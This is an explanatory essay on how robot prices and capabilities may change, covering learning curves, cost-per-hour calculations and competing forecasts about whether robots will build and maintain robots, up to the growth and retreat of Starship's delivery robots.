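# Robot prices, robot performance and whether robots can build and maintain robots

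## What it means for robots to get cheaper and better

A robot is a machine that senses its surroundings and acts on them physically under the control of a computer. Forecasters disagree about how fast robots will become cheaper and more capable. Some expect them to follow computers, with prices falling steeply and robots eventually building other robots. Others expect them to improve slowly, like ordinary machinery, and to need people to make and repair them. The two groups often cite different kinds of price, and both rely on "laws" of technological progress that engineers first worked out for aeroplanes and computer chips.

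The word "robot" covers several quite different machines. The industrial arm is the usual factory robot, a programmable chain of joints, normally fixed in place, that welds, moves or assembles parts. An actuator, which combines a motor with its gearing, sensor and controller, drives each joint. Humanoids are general-purpose robots with arms and a roughly human shape, on legs or wheels, and they need many more actuators than an industrial arm. Four-legged robots climb stairs and cross rough ground, mostly to carry cameras and instruments around industrial sites. Simple wheeled robots move goods across warehouse floors and need very few moving joints. A fall in the price of a small four-legged robot is therefore poor evidence about the price of a welding arm, which has to hold a heavy tool steady for years.

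### Four prices for one robot

In an example with invented figures, a manufacturer spends $15,000 on parts, assembly and testing for a robot arm, which is the arm's production cost. The bill of materials lists only the parts and their costs. The manufacturer sells the arm for $25,000, and the difference has to cover research, sales staff and profit. The buyer also needs a gripper, safety fencing, changes to the production line and some weeks of an engineer's time, which bring the total, called the installed price, to $75,000.

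A robot's list price is the price its maker advertises. An average selling price is the maker's revenue divided by the number of units sold, so it can change with the mix of robots sold even if every price stays the same. A firm that sells 100 large arms at $40,000 and 100 small ones at $20,000 has an average selling price of $30,000. If it sells 100 large arms and 300 small ones at the same prices the next year, the average drops to $25,000.

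The fourth figure, cost per useful hour, is everything spent on the robot over its life divided by the hours of human-equivalent work it delivers. A rough estimate can use the method that *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing* (Nordhaus, 2007) applied to computers. It charges 10% of the purchase price a year for interest and 10% for depreciation, and spreads the total over 2,000 hours of use. For the $75,000 arm, the charge is $15,000 a year. With another $5,000 a year for electricity, maintenance and supervision, the arm costs $10 for each hour it runs. If it works at half a person's pace, a useful hour costs $20.

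The same progress can change the four figures by very different amounts. If the maker halves its production cost and passes on the whole saving, the installed price falls from $75,000 to $67,500, and the cost of an hour falls from $10 to $9.25. Doubling the arm's working speed, with no change in any price, would halve the cost of a useful hour. A much cheaper robot therefore may not make robot labour much cheaper.

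Price comparisons in computing can mislead in the same way. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, prices Nvidia's chips at what outside customers pay, which includes Nvidia's profit margin, but prices Google's and Amazon's in-house chips at roughly what the two companies pay their manufacturers. It warns that this makes the in-house chips look cheaper by comparison. In another data series, Epoch AI counts each chip together with its share of the server around it, which is roughly the closest equivalent computing has to an installed price.

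### Why price needs quality beside it

Suppose a robot arm costs $30,000 and places ten parts a minute, and another released five years later costs the same and places twenty. A price series would show no progress, but the price for each part per minute of capacity has fallen from $3,000 to $1,500, so the quality-adjusted price has halved. The buyer gains only where speed matters. A faster arm is worth no more if it spends most of its day waiting for a slow press.

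Chips are a more extreme case because their sticker price has gone up. By Epoch AI's figures, Nvidia's GB300 costs about 5.5 times the 2016 launch price of its P100, after inflation, and delivers roughly 200 times the performance, so a dollar buys about 37 times as much computing. Official statistics can miss much of this kind of improvement. Between 2000 and 2005, the US producer price index for semiconductors fell by about 6% a year. But *Twenty-first century progress in computing* (Coyle and Hampton, 2023) measured how fast ordinary processors ran a standard set of programs and found that the cost of a given amount of computation fell by about 36% a year over the same period.

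Price per unit of performance is harder to measure for robots than for processors. A processor has an agreed, if rough, unit of output, but an arm has speed, reach, payload, precision and reliability, and any single index has to weight them. A humanoid also has the range of tasks it can manage, which may matter more than the rest together. Nordhaus faced a similar problem with computers, since an adding machine of 1900 could not have run a modern test program. He linked a series of changing tests together and judged that the result, if anything, understated the fall in cost. The same difficulty arises when a robot does a job no earlier robot could do, and comparing its price with an earlier robot's does not resolve it.

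### Moore's law and Wright's law

In 1965 Gordon Moore, who later co-founded the chip maker Intel, observed that the number of transistors on a chip was doubling every year. Later versions of the rule put the doubling time at eighteen months to two years. Economists have since generalised the rule to say that the cost of a technology falls by a constant percentage each year. The formula is C = c·e^(−mt), where C is the cost, c is the starting cost, t is time in years and m sets how fast the cost falls. Cost in this formula depends on time, not on how many units anyone makes.

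Theodore Wright, an aeronautical engineer, had proposed a different rule in 1936, after studying the cost of aircraft. His law ties cost to experience:

C = a·X^b

Here C is the cost of a unit, X is the total number of units made so far, a is the cost of the first unit, and b is a negative number. Each time X doubles, the cost of a unit is multiplied by 2^b, so it falls by the fraction 1 − 2^b. Engineers call that fraction the learning rate, which is unrelated to the term in machine learning.

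With a learning rate of 20%, cost falls by 20% each time cumulative production doubles. Three doublings bring it down to 51% of its starting level (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8), so cost roughly halves by the time the industry has made eight times as many units as at the start. With a learning rate of 50%, cost halves after one doubling. To cut cost tenfold, cumulative production must grow about 1,300-fold at the 20% rate but only tenfold at the 50% rate. A forecast of very cheap robots therefore depends heavily on the assumed learning rate.

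How fast costs fall also depends on how much an industry has already produced. An industry with decades of output may need ten years to double its cumulative total, so a 20% learning rate lowers its costs by only about 2% a year. With the same learning rate, a new industry that doubles its total every year lowers its costs by the full 20% annually. Humanoids are like the new industry and industrial arms are much closer to the old one, so their prices could fall at very different speeds even if both follow the same learning curve.

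Wright's law is harder to apply to young products, whose designs are still changing. *Modeling of technological performance trends using design theory* (2016) points out that Wright considered only cheaper manufacture of a fixed design, as workers gained experience, wasted less material and had better tools. A humanoid maker that redesigns its robot every year or so may save more through the redesign than it would through practice, or it may lose some of the experience gained in making the old design.

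### Why the two laws are hard to tell apart

Moore's law treats time as the driver of progress, while Wright's law treats cumulative production as the driver. In 1979 Devendra Sahal showed that the two laws are equivalent whenever production grows exponentially. If cumulative production is X = X₀·e^(gt), then t = ln(X/X₀)/g. Substituting this into Moore's formula gives a cost proportional to X^(−m/g), which is Wright's law with b = −m/g. For example, a product whose cost falls 10% a year while its cumulative output grows 30% a year has a learning rate of about 24%. It is impossible to tell from those figures alone whether time or production caused the cost to fall.

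Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, tested such laws against past data. They collected cost and production figures for 62 technologies, including chemicals, energy equipment and computer hardware, over spans of 10 to 39 years. For each technology, they fitted a formula to the data up to some past date, forecast the later costs and compared the forecasts with what happened. They tried six formulas, including a rule by Goddard in which only the current year's output matters, as it would if economies of scale explained all changes in cost.

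Wright's law forecast best, with Moore's law close behind. Goddard's rule did worse over short horizons, which suggests that accumulated experience matters beyond the effect of scale. A formula combining Moore's and Wright's laws fitted past data well but forecast so badly that Nagy and colleagues dropped it. They also found that cumulative production had grown roughly exponentially in almost every case, and that the fitted value of b closely matched Sahal's prediction. A later test, *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017), also found Wright's law only slightly more accurate than Moore's, and the two laws' forecasts usually missed in the same direction by similar amounts.

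If production itself drives down the cost of robots, a company or government can make them cheap sooner by ordering many of them. Large early orders mostly buy expensive robots if time and outside research lower the cost instead. Data from industries that grew steadily cannot show which explanation is right.

Nagy and colleagues found that the size of forecast errors varied about ten times more between technologies than between formulas. Technologies also improve at different speeds. Information technologies improve fast, while beer production and offshore gas pipelines follow the same kind of curve much more slowly. Similarly, Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, found that the costs of 53 technologies tended to fall exponentially but at different rates. So the existence of a learning curve for robots would not by itself show that robots will get cheap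 quickly, because that depends on the rate, which has to be measured.

Even when the rate at which a technology gets cheaper has been measured, forecasts of its future cost have a wide margin of error. When Nagy and colleagues projected the cost of electricity from home solar panels, their central estimate for 2020 was 6 cents a kilowatt-hour, with an expected range of 3 to 12. For 2030 it was 2 cents, with a range of 0.4 to 11. Those projections drew on more than thirty years of solar data. Humanoids would not qualify for the study, which required ten unbroken years of data on a product that stayed comparable throughout. They have been on sale in any number for only a few years, and their makers keep changing what counts as a unit. Nordhaus raised a further problem in Scientific American's *Moore's Law Found to Apply to Evolution of Technologies Beyond Transistors*. Technologies that failed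 in the market leave no long cost series, so the averages describe only the survivors.

### The computing benchmark

Optimists about robots have the example of computing in mind. By Nordhaus's estimate, the cost of a unit of computation fell by a factor of about seven trillion between 1850, when clerks calculated by hand, and 2006. Most of the fall came after progress sped up sharply around 1944. Before the Second World War, progress was close to the 3% or so a year typical of the whole economy. The cost then fell by about 31% a year from 1945 to 1980, and by about 47% a year after 1980. (These are ordinary percentages, converted from Nordhaus's logarithmic rates of 37% and 64%.) Rapid progress therefore began well before Moore's observation, with vacuum tubes and then separate transistors, and continued with microchips.

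The fall in computing costs later slowed. On Coyle and Hampton's figures, converted to ordinary percentages, the cost of computation on general-purpose processors fell by about 19% a year between 2005 and 2015 but only 3% a year between 2015 and 2022. One reason is that after about 2004, engineers could no longer pack more transistors into the same area of chip without raising its power use, and the extra heat kept clock speeds from rising. The cost of computation on graphics processors, which do many calculations in parallel and now run most AI, fell faster, by about 17% a year after 2015. Grace (2017), writing for the forecasting project AI Impacts, had already noticed that a tenfold fall in the price of computing seemed to be taking about twelve years, up from about four.

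AI chips have since brought back something like the old pace. Epoch AI estimates that the performance an average dollar buys grew by 49% a year between 2023 and 2025, doubling every 1.7 years. At that rate, the cost of a given level of performance falls by about 33% a year. Price-performance barely moved until mid-2024, then roughly doubled in a year as buyers switched to a new generation of Nvidia chips.

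The cost of using AI has fallen faster still. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, tracked the lowest cost of reaching a fixed score on five tests of mathematics, science and games, and found that it fell about 13-fold a year. In early 2025 an OpenAI model needed about 30 cents a question to score 75% on a test of PhD-level science. Less than 18 months later, another model matched that score for 0.04 cents a question. The decline is fastest when a capability is new, at 66% a quarter, and slows to 32% a quarter after two years.

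Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2026), in *The Price of Progress*, put the yearly fall lower, at five- to tenfold, between April 2024 and November 2025. They also found that the cost of running the most advanced models rose three- to eighteenfold a year, because the models were larger and did more reasoning for each answer. A robot that can work with last year's level of intelligence therefore benefits from falling prices, while one that needs the newest model faces rising costs.

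Physical products have become cheaper more slowly. The Epoch AI study compared AI with older technologies, and Pplware's *Nem a eletricidade, nem as baterias* lists the yearly rates. Computing became 1.51 times cheaper each year from 1940 to 2001, lithium-ion batteries 1.16 times from 1991 to 2024, and American household electricity 1.05 times from 1892 to 1973. Batteries, which fell in price by about 14% a year, are probably a better guide than processors to how fast a robot's body will get cheaper, because batteries, motors and gearboxes all contain a lot of metal and cannot shrink indefinitely and still work.

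A robot contains both kinds of technology. If computing accounts for $1 of an arm's $10 hourly cost, free computing saves only 10%. Better software can reduce the cost of useful work by much more if it makes the robot faster, lets it recover from its own mistakes or saves the buyer weeks of programming, because those gains spread the cost of the whole machine over more work.

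## The view that robots will get cheap fast and then build themselves

People who expect robots to become very cheap think that better bodies and better software will reinforce each other. They argue that robots can start out cheaper by using parts that other industries already make in bulk, and that the cost of each robot will fall as makers build more. They expect AI to give robots enough skill to do ordinary physical work. They also think that once robots take over the labour of making robots, costs will keep falling because human wages will no longer limit how low they can go.

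Adam Dorr, research director of the forecasting group RethinkX, and Benjamin Todd, a writer who co-founded the careers charity 80,000 Hours, have estimated how this would affect prices. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the AI evaluation organisation METR, and Alex Gajewski, a co-founder of the Californian robotics lab Pantograph, say more about when robots will have the necessary skill.

### How parts and volume lower the price

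Drones and electric cars explain why robots are getting cheaper. Ritesh Ragavender, who runs the robot maker Reflex, points out in the Hindustan Times that the drone industry created a market for small, strong, efficient electric motors, which engineers can adapt for robot arms and fingers. Electric cars did the same for batteries. In the mid-2000s Ludovic Righetti, a roboticist at New York University, worked with a humanoid that cost around $1 million, and an equivalent Chinese machine now costs about $50,000. The price fell roughly 14% a year, about as fast as the price of batteries. Much of the fall was recent. The average price of a humanoid from the Chinese maker Unitree fell 72% between 2023 and 2025, although a shift towards smaller models may explain part of that.

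For the second step, Benjamin Todd (2025), in *How quickly could robots scale up?*, started from a humanoid costing about $100,000 and world output of perhaps 10,000 a year. He assumed that each doubling of production would cut the cost by 20%, as happened with solar energy, and considered this a reasonable middle value because estimates for other industries run from 5% to 40%. A thousandfold increase in production is about ten doublings, which would bring the cost down to about $10,700 ($100,000 × 0.8¹⁰). Todd rounds this to $10,000, roughly what a car costs to make.

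He then argues that a humanoid's cost might eventually fall another tenfold, to $1,000, because it contains only about a tenth as much material as a car. He doubles this to $2,000 in case the parts for fine movement stay hard to make. This last stage is more speculative than the learning curve because it assumes that a robot's materials can become about as cheap to shape and assemble as a car's.

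The projected price depends heavily on the assumed 20% fall in cost with each doubling of production. At the bottom of Todd's range, ten doublings bring the robot's price to about $60,000, and at the top they bring it to about $600. *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), from Forethought, a research group that studies the effects of advanced AI, lists how many doublings of production it took to halve costs in various sectors: one to two and a half for computer hardware, up to ten for some chemicals, and three for the economy as a whole. Todd's 20% means about three doublings. The only figure for robots, one doubling, comes from the investment firm ARK Invest without the raw data, and Forethought says it has no trustworthy experience curve for robots.

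Ten doublings could happen quickly. According to Gândul's *Previziunile lui Elon Musk la reuniunea G20*, makers shipped 19,100 humanoids in the first half of 2026, up from 5,100 in the same period a year earlier. That is nearly two doublings in a year, and at that pace ten would take a little over five years. Todd treats 30% annual growth as a lower bound because many large companies have sustained it, and at that rate ten doublings would take about 26 years.

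Todd's route to very high volume is to convert existing car factories. The world makes about 90 million cars a year, which at 1,500 kg each weigh 135 billion kg in total. If robots weigh 80 kg and the factories convert at 50% efficiency, the same industry could reach nearly a billion robots a year, perhaps in under five years. Carmakers switched to making planes and tanks within a few years during the Second World War. In the interview summary *Daniel Kokotajlo on AI 2027*, Daniel Kokotajlo, the forecaster behind the scenario *AI 2027*, also describes car factories converting to robot production, and he expects superintelligent AI to create a robot economy within months. Todd reckons that without conversion, going from 10,000 robots a year to a billion would take 17 years even if output doubled annually.

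Tesla has begun a small trial of the idea. It now makes its Optimus humanoid robot in Fremont, California, in a space where it used to build electric cars, according to ETV Bharat's *Tesla Starts Optimus Robot Production, Musk Eyes 20,000 Units A Week* (2026). Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, wants to make 20,000 a week by the end of 2027. That would be about a million a year, more than 25 times the current world rate but a thousandth of Todd's billion. Musk has warned investors that output will grow slowly at first.

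One reader told Todd that weight is the wrong measure. The reader said that a car plant depends on several layers of suppliers, and that a humanoid's joints need tolerances closer to those of surgical robots or chip-making equipment, which firms still largely build by hand. The reader thought scaling up would take 20 years. In the post, Todd had asked people who know manufacturing how feasible the conversion would be, and had acknowledged that another input, such as a type of sensor, might become the bottleneck.

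### What an hour of robot labour would cost

Adam Dorr's *The Painful Truth about AI & Robotics* gives the best-known calculation. A robot with a lifetime cost of $10,000 that works 22 hours a day for five years works 40,150 hours, so each hour costs 25 cents. RethinkX's *How much will robots cost in the future?* (2026) repeats the calculation but adds electricity and maintenance, so the 25 cents is the purchase price spread over the robot's working life.

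Todd's version includes the running costs. His $10,000 robot works around the clock and lasts three years, so its purchase price comes to about 38 cents an hour. Maintenance at a third of the purchase price each year adds another 38 cents. Optimus draws about 0.3 kilowatts, so electricity adds 3 cents. The AI that controls the robot might cost $10 an hour at first, which Todd estimated by pricing the text and video a person takes in at the rate for o1, then OpenAI's most expensive model. He assumes this cost falls by two-thirds each year, which brings it under 2 cents after six years. The total is about 80 cents an hour, or 20 cents for the $2,000 robot.

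So in the early years the AI costs far more than the machine. Todd's figure of a threefold yearly fall in AI costs is cautious compared with the 13-fold fall that Roodman and Bye measured, but it would be too optimistic for robots that always needed the newest models.

RethinkX expects robot labour to enter the market at well under $10 an hour and to fall below $1 before 2035 and below 10 cents before 2045. In the group's earlier costing, *Near-zero cost labor*, Seba, Dorr and Libby put the lifetime cost of a first-generation humanoid between $40,000 and $200,000. They assumed it would work 7,000 hours a year for three years, or roughly 20,000 hours, which gives $2 to $10 an hour from 2025. They guessed that the cost would fall at least tenfold every eight years, so a starting cost of $10 would fall to at most $1 in 2033 and 10 cents in 2041.

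A 20% learning rate alone is unlikely to achieve this. At that rate, each tenfold fall requires cumulative production to grow about 1,300-fold. If the world had made 10,000 humanoids at the start, the first tenfold fall would arrive at about 13 million robots and the second at about 16 billion, or two for every person alive. Todd's fastest scenario, with a billion robots a year from about 2030, would only just reach that total by 2045. The later part of the path therefore also requires a steeper learning rate, robots that last longer or work faster, or robots that make each other cheaply. RethinkX relies mainly on the last of these, which it calls "autocatalysis".

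RethinkX admits that its figures rest on assumptions about lifespan, working hours, reliability and purchase price. It also says that early robots are less reliable and wear out sooner, that software, downtime and installation add to the cost, and that rare-earth supplies could cause setbacks. Its survey of current prices includes robots that rent for roughly $10 to $30 an hour, more than the price at which it expects robot labour to enter the market. 1X instead charges by the month for its home robot NEO. The rent is $499, or about $3 an hour if the robot works 160 hours a month and much less if it works day and night.

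### Whether robots lack brains or bodies

In *Self-sufficient AI*, Ajeya Cotra (2026) forecasts a population of AI systems that could go on copying itself indefinitely if every human died. Robots would have to mine the raw materials, build and repair the power plants, and maintain the industries that make the chips. Cotra thinks such a population might exist within five years and more likely than not will within ten. She expects companies to automate their own production as soon as AI can handle it, and doubts that regulation or habit would delay the AI industry by more than a couple of years.

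Cotra's forecast depends on why today's humanoids are not very useful, which she debated with the technology journalist Timothy B. Lee, who took the sceptical side, in *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?* She leans towards thinking that robots lack good control more than good bodies, as she believes was true of self-driving cars. If she is right, a software breakthrough would make thousands of existing machines useful at once, and factories would already be turning out more. If the bodies are the problem, most of the machines now in use would need replacing first.

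Teleoperation, in which a person steers a robot from a distance, is a partial test of whether robots' bodies are good enough. If a person can do a job through the robot's cameras and grippers, the robot lacks only the control to do it alone. According to Inc. Russia, Reflex uses remote operators in countries with cheaper labour to steer its wheeled robots in a warehouse run by the logistics company GXO, and Reflex says one operator can handle several machines. This supports Cotra's view for moving goods around a warehouse, but it is much weaker evidence for work that depends on touch. Righetti says that even very dexterous robot hands cannot match the sensitivity of human ones, which can find a single grain of sand by feel.

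Cotra expects robot control to improve the way language models did. Programmers first automated arithmetic and chess with specialised methods. Models then became able to code, converse and write essays at around the same time, once companies trained them on a very broad range of text. She thinks general-purpose robots will likewise take on mining, construction and repair after specialised machines have taken the easier jobs. In a later post in her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, she adds that AI may soon do most AI research itself, and that the resulting systems could learn to operate robots from far less data than today's models need. After that, she argues, the main work left will be deploying AI widely enough and manufacturing enough machines for it to control.

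She says she could change her mind depending on whether robots lack good hands because nobody knows how to build them or because building them isn't profitable yet. She would also push her dates back if general-purpose robotics stagnated over the next couple of years.

Gajewski makes a narrower forecast with an earlier date, that a robot will be able to assemble others like itself in less than two years from December 2026, or by late 2028. He argues that once a robot can reliably perform a series of dexterous acts, existing AI will already be able to chain them into complex tasks. Language models do plan well, and some can already control machines they were not designed for. OpenAI's Astra, connected to a robot arm and a camera, taught itself to paint a picture of the Golden Gate Bridge. But small errors that are acceptable in a painting would ruin a gearbox, and Gajewski's argument assumes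 reliable dexterity, which robots still lack.

Some robot makers hope AI will supply the dexterity as well. TechRadar's *'The beginning of The Matrix'* (2026) reports that Unitree is building a system in which AI writes and tests the code and simulations that train its robots, and people assess the results. Unitree's founder, Wang Xingxing, says its robots could be cleaning rooms as early as 2027.

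### When robots do the work of making robots

Gajewski is talking about robots assembling parts that someone else has made. Dorr means much more when he says that robots will cost "a lot less than $10,000" once they build all the robots, because in RethinkX's scenario they also mine the materials and generate the energy. If assembly wages were a tenth of the cost of a $10,000 robot, using robots only for assembly would save at most $1,000.

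Replacing labour throughout the supply chain would save more. Forethought puts human labour at very roughly half the cost of producing physical capital, so free labour would cut the $10,000 to about $5,000. Going lower would require cheaper machinery, materials and energy. Robots could help lower those costs, but only after building new mines, power plants and factories. Forethought doubts that any single robot will copy itself. It expects many factories to do the copying together, with the first doubling taking around a year.

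Musk makes the boldest version of the claim. According to International Business Times' *5 Wild Tech Predictions Elon Musk Says Will Reshape The World*, he told a G20 meeting in September 2026 that robot manufacturing would become recursive and that well over a billion humanoids would exist in ten years, each about five times as productive as a person. If makers ship about 40,000 humanoids in 2026, output would have to grow about 2.6-fold a year for a decade for the total to reach a billion. Output grew faster than that over the past year, but from a very small base.

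### How the sum changes with its premises

The figure of 25 cents an hour assumes that a steady learning rate brings the robot's price down to $10,000, and that the robot lasts five years, works almost without a break and gets as much done in an hour as a person would. The table weakens each of these assumptions in turn, still counting only the purchase price.

| Premise changed | Purchase cost per useful hour |
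|---|---|
| None (RethinkX's sum) | $0.25 |
| Learning rate of 10%, so the robot costs $35,000 after ten doublings | $0.87 |
| Three-year life | $0.42 |
| One shift, 2,000 hours a year | $1.00 |
| Half a person's pace | $0.50 |
| All four changes | about $12 |

The changes multiply, so together they raise the cost nearly 50-fold. Even $12 an hour is below the $13 to $26 that Forethought gives for American labourers, although the $12 leaves out maintenance, supervision and installation. Robots could therefore undercut wages in rich countries even under fairly poor assumptions, provided they can do the job. Labour would be nearly free only if all four premises held at once. RethinkX calls both the direction and the magnitude of its forecast "robust", but this calculation supports the direction much better than the magnitude.

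Two of the premises are also in tension. Seba and colleagues chose a three-year life because they expected early robots to become obsolete quickly, as early smartphones did. The faster robots improve, the sooner owners will scrap the old ones, which spreads each robot's purchase price over fewer hours of work.

A robot in near-constant use needs enough power and enough work. Reflex says its wheeled robot runs for more than 16 hours, compared with two or three for legged machines, so a legged robot would need swappable batteries or a cable to approach RethinkX's 22 hours. Any robot would also need work that lasts day and night, which a warehouse may have but a household that uses one to wash dishes and fold clothes probably does not.

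Human-level output matters most, because the learning curve also depends on it. Todd says his estimates assume that robots can truly substitute for people, and that demand will probably be lower while their work is poor. Without that demand, makers may never reach the ten doublings that bring the price down. Counterpoint, a research firm, found that more than 60% of the robots shipped in the first half of 2026 went to entertainment, data collection or research. Most of the current growth therefore comes from buyers who do not yet need a robot to match a worker.

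## The view that robots will improve like other machinery and still need people

Timothy B. Lee, the journalist who took the sceptical side against Cotra, puts the chance that AI systems and robots will be able to operate without human labour within 20 years at under 10%. His median estimate is 50 years, and he sees a 10% to 20% chance that it never happens. Cotra and Lee agree that costs fall predictably once an industry is making a product in volume, but they disagree about whether today's humanoids are that product. Lee thinks they are not. Once someone has built a humanoid with roughly human abilities, he expects it to take another 10 to 20 years before the world has 100 million or a billion that are cheap and easy to repair.

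Much of the engineering case comes from the roboticist Rodney Brooks. He led the AI laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), co-founded iRobot, and later founded Rethink Robotics, which sold thousands of robots with humanlike upper bodies to factories. His current company, Robust.AI, makes wheeled warehouse robots, so he has a commercial interest in the question.

### Why a robot cannot shrink like a chip

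*Parallels between Generative AI and Humanoid Robots* (Brooks, 2025) argues that robot prices won't fall as computer prices did, because computers got cheap for a reason that doesn't apply to robots. A digital circuit only has to register whether a current is flowing, so engineers could halve the current about 22 times, to roughly a four-millionth of its original level, and the circuit still worked. A robot arm needs the same force to lift a 10 kg box however it is designed. Brooks thinks today's robots may be about four times as large as their work requires, which would allow their price to halve perhaps twice.

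Making the whole robot smaller also limits what it can do. A robot twice as tall weighs about eight times as much, and its motors need about eight times as much energy to keep it upright. If it falls, that energy goes into its flailing legs, and Brooks advises people to stay three metres away from a full-size walking robot. In his *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* (Brooks, 2026), he notes that many makers are turning to lighter humanoids. These are safer, but they cannot carry much or help an elderly person out of bed.

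Brooks's fourfold limit covers only the savings from using less material, so larger output, cheaper parts and thinner profit margins could lower prices further. Unitree's average price has already fallen almost fourfold, perhaps partly because of smaller models. Even if prices fell only fourfold, a $50,000 humanoid would cost $12,500, or 31 cents an hour on RethinkX's assumptions. That limit would, however, rule out the later falls to Todd's $2,000 robot or RethinkX's 10 cents an hour.

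### Touch, and the data that leaves it out

The smooth skin of a human hand contains about 17,000 touch receptors, including about 1,000 in each fingertip. Brooks illustrates their importance with two videos from Roland Johansson's laboratory at Umeå University. In the first, a woman takes a match from a box and lights it in seven seconds. In the second, her fingertips are anaesthetised, and she fumbles repeatedly and takes four times as long, although she can still see the match and feel the forces in her muscles. She still lights it, so the videos are better evidence that touch speeds up such work than that the work requires it.

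Humanoid makers hope that robots will learn to use their hands from large numbers of examples, as AI systems learned to transcribe speech, label images and write. Brooks replies in *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* (2025) that engineers in those fields already knew how to capture the right signal. Telephone engineers had worked out which parts of a sound a listener needs to understand speech, and people already used writing to communicate with others they had never met. Nobody has a comparable way to record touch, store it and play it back.

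Tesla, for example, had workers wear cameras while they folded shirts, and used the video to train Optimus. The video shows where the fingers are but not how hard they press. Teleoperation captures little more. Benjie Holson, a colleague of Brooks at Robust.AI, points out that operators usually can't feel the force at the robot's wrists and can do little with its fingers except open and close them. He guesses that the resulting precision is 1 to 3 centimetres, which is good enough for folding towels.

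Brooks also thinks robots are learning the wrong thing. The usual methods train a robot to choose its next movement from what its sensors detect at that moment. People seem to follow a plan and use touch to adjust it, so a robot may need to learn both the plan and the adjustments. He predicts that the dexterity of robots in real use will remain "pathetic compared to human hands" beyond 2036, though he expects it to improve markedly.

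One reader of the essay objected that sceptics once made the same argument about language. They held that a machine could not master words without experience of the things the words describe, but language models then mastered them from text alone. Brooks acknowledges that this success astonished him. The comparison is imperfect because people write for readers who were not there, so they put most of what a reader needs on the page. A video of someone tightening a screw doesn't record how much force they used, so a robot learning from it has to infer the force.

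Another reply is that robots could use different senses. Clara Collier, who moderated the debate between Cotra and Lee, described the argument that a car's cameras cannot do everything a human eye does, but radar and laser scanners make up for it, and that a robot hand might likewise combine pressure and infrared sensors. When a reader put a similar point to Brooks, he answered that he was not arguing against such solutions, only against training with ordinary cameras alone. That makes his claim much narrower, since it counts against the methods Tesla and the humanoid maker Figure had announced but not against skilled robot hands in general.

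Researchers at MIT have already tried one alternative, a robot hand with touch sensors that an operator wears alongside their own hand to record contact along with each finger movement. Brooks calls this a step beyond visual data. His long forecast therefore depends partly on laboratory results being slow to become products. Wladawsky-Berger (2025) quotes his rule of thumb that a robot skill takes at least ten years to go from a demonstration to working 99.9% of the time.

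The Economist's November 2026 report, which the Hindustan Times carried, seems to contradict Brooks. It found that the best robot hands now match or surpass the dexterity of human ones. But the same report includes Righetti's doubts about their sense of touch, which is Brooks's concern, so robot hands may have caught up with human hands only in movement. The Economist's editorial that month, *Robots will have a staggering economic impact*, judged that workable humanoids "do not look far off", while noting that robots still struggle to fold a bedsheet. The Spanish version, Infobae's *Los robots tendrán un impacto económico asombroso* (2026), adds that by one measure the physical abilities of language models connected to robots double every two months. If that trend extends to tasks that depend on touch, robots could quickly overtake a ten-year forecast.

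### Cheaper machines that do most of the job

Even a humanoid with good hands would have to compete with simpler machines. Lee thinks that for most tasks a company can already buy a robot that is cheaper, sturdier and easier to repair than a humanoid and does 90% of the work, while a person does things like carrying parts to it. He expects companies to automate 95% to 99% of many jobs this way and to keep paying people for the rest. If people do 1% of the work, an industry can grow a hundredfold before it needs as many workers as it started with, but it still needs people to grow.

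In his newsletter General Robots, Holson calculated what a humanoid would have to achieve to pay for itself, using figures from about 2024. A $60,000 robot that lasts three years costs $20,000 a year. Two repairs a year, including the work lost during them, cost $4,000, and remote and on-site supervision costs $2,000, bringing the total to $26,000. A worker on one shift, six days a week, costs the employer about $75,000 a year at $30 an hour. Holson took off 15% because a robot cannot switch to other useful tasks when its main job runs out, which left about $64,000. He then divided by three because robots were slow. On these figures, the robot would produce about $21,000 of value a year and cost $26,000.

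Holson's prices are out of date. He thought it would be nearly impossible to get the cost of a humanoid down to $30,000, but Unitree's average selling price in 2025 was about $23,000. That average includes small models. The table uses Holson's figures for everything except the price of the robot.

| Price of the robot | Yearly cost | How many times slower than a person it can be and still break even |
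|---|---|---|
| $60,000 | $26,000 | 2.5 |
| $50,000 | $22,700 | 2.8 |
| $10,000 | $9,300 | 6.8 |
| Free | $6,000 | 10.6 |

At Everyday Robots, the Google project where Holson used to work, engineers made a special effort to speed up table-wiping and got it down to 45 seconds. A person took 4.5 seconds and did a better job. At the robot's pace, even a free robot would barely cover the cost of looking after it. The price of the machine matters much more once the robot works at a third of human speed or better, so falling prices alone will not determine whether humanoids are profitable.

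Lee would change his mind if humanoids became very cheap and reliable, even with poor hands, because companies could redesign other machines around them, with bigger knobs for example, and get most tasks done. He therefore treats a rapid rise in the number of humanoids as an early sign that he is wrong. Cotra would also count progress by specialised robots, as long as they take over more of the work of making chips, power and machines.

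### The delivery robots that worked and spread slowly

Lee cites Starship Technologies' delivery robot, which has no hands, as evidence that a working robot may still spread slowly. The company, which two founders of Skype started in 2014, makes a six-wheeled robot that delivers groceries and meals at about four miles an hour. At first, each robot cost $5,500, against a target of $2,250, and could cross a road unaided only half the time, according to MIT Technology Review's *Why sidewalk delivery robots still need safety drivers too*. The company employed 100 people to steer robots out of trouble.

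Starship's robots began work at George Mason University in Virginia in January 2019 and made half a million deliveries there in five years, according to The Spoon's *Half a Million Deliveries & Counting* (2024). Lee ordered a doughnut on the campus and got it without difficulty. On another campus, he writes in Full Stack Economics' *I ordered robot takeout on two campuses with wildly different results*, a woman on a scooter had to carry a rival company's robot across the street. He was optimistic about Starship. In a 2020 article, now available as Webex's *The pandemic is bringing us closer to our robot takeout future*, he suggested that human food delivery could seem anachronistic "in a decade or two".

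*Robot med sex hjul levererar pizza billigare än människor* (Stenlund, 2026) reports that Starship had 127 robots in 2018 and 2,414 at the end of 2025, and that people now have to intervene about 87% less often per kilometre. In June 2026 Starship Technologies (2026) said it had more than 3,000 robots in eight countries and charged $3 to $4 less per delivery than a courier. *Delivery Robots Abandon College Campuses Like A Failed Military Occupation* (King, 2026) reports that the company also announced it was winding down its American campus service, which covered more than 60 campuses. More than 1,200 robots would move to grocery and hot food delivery.

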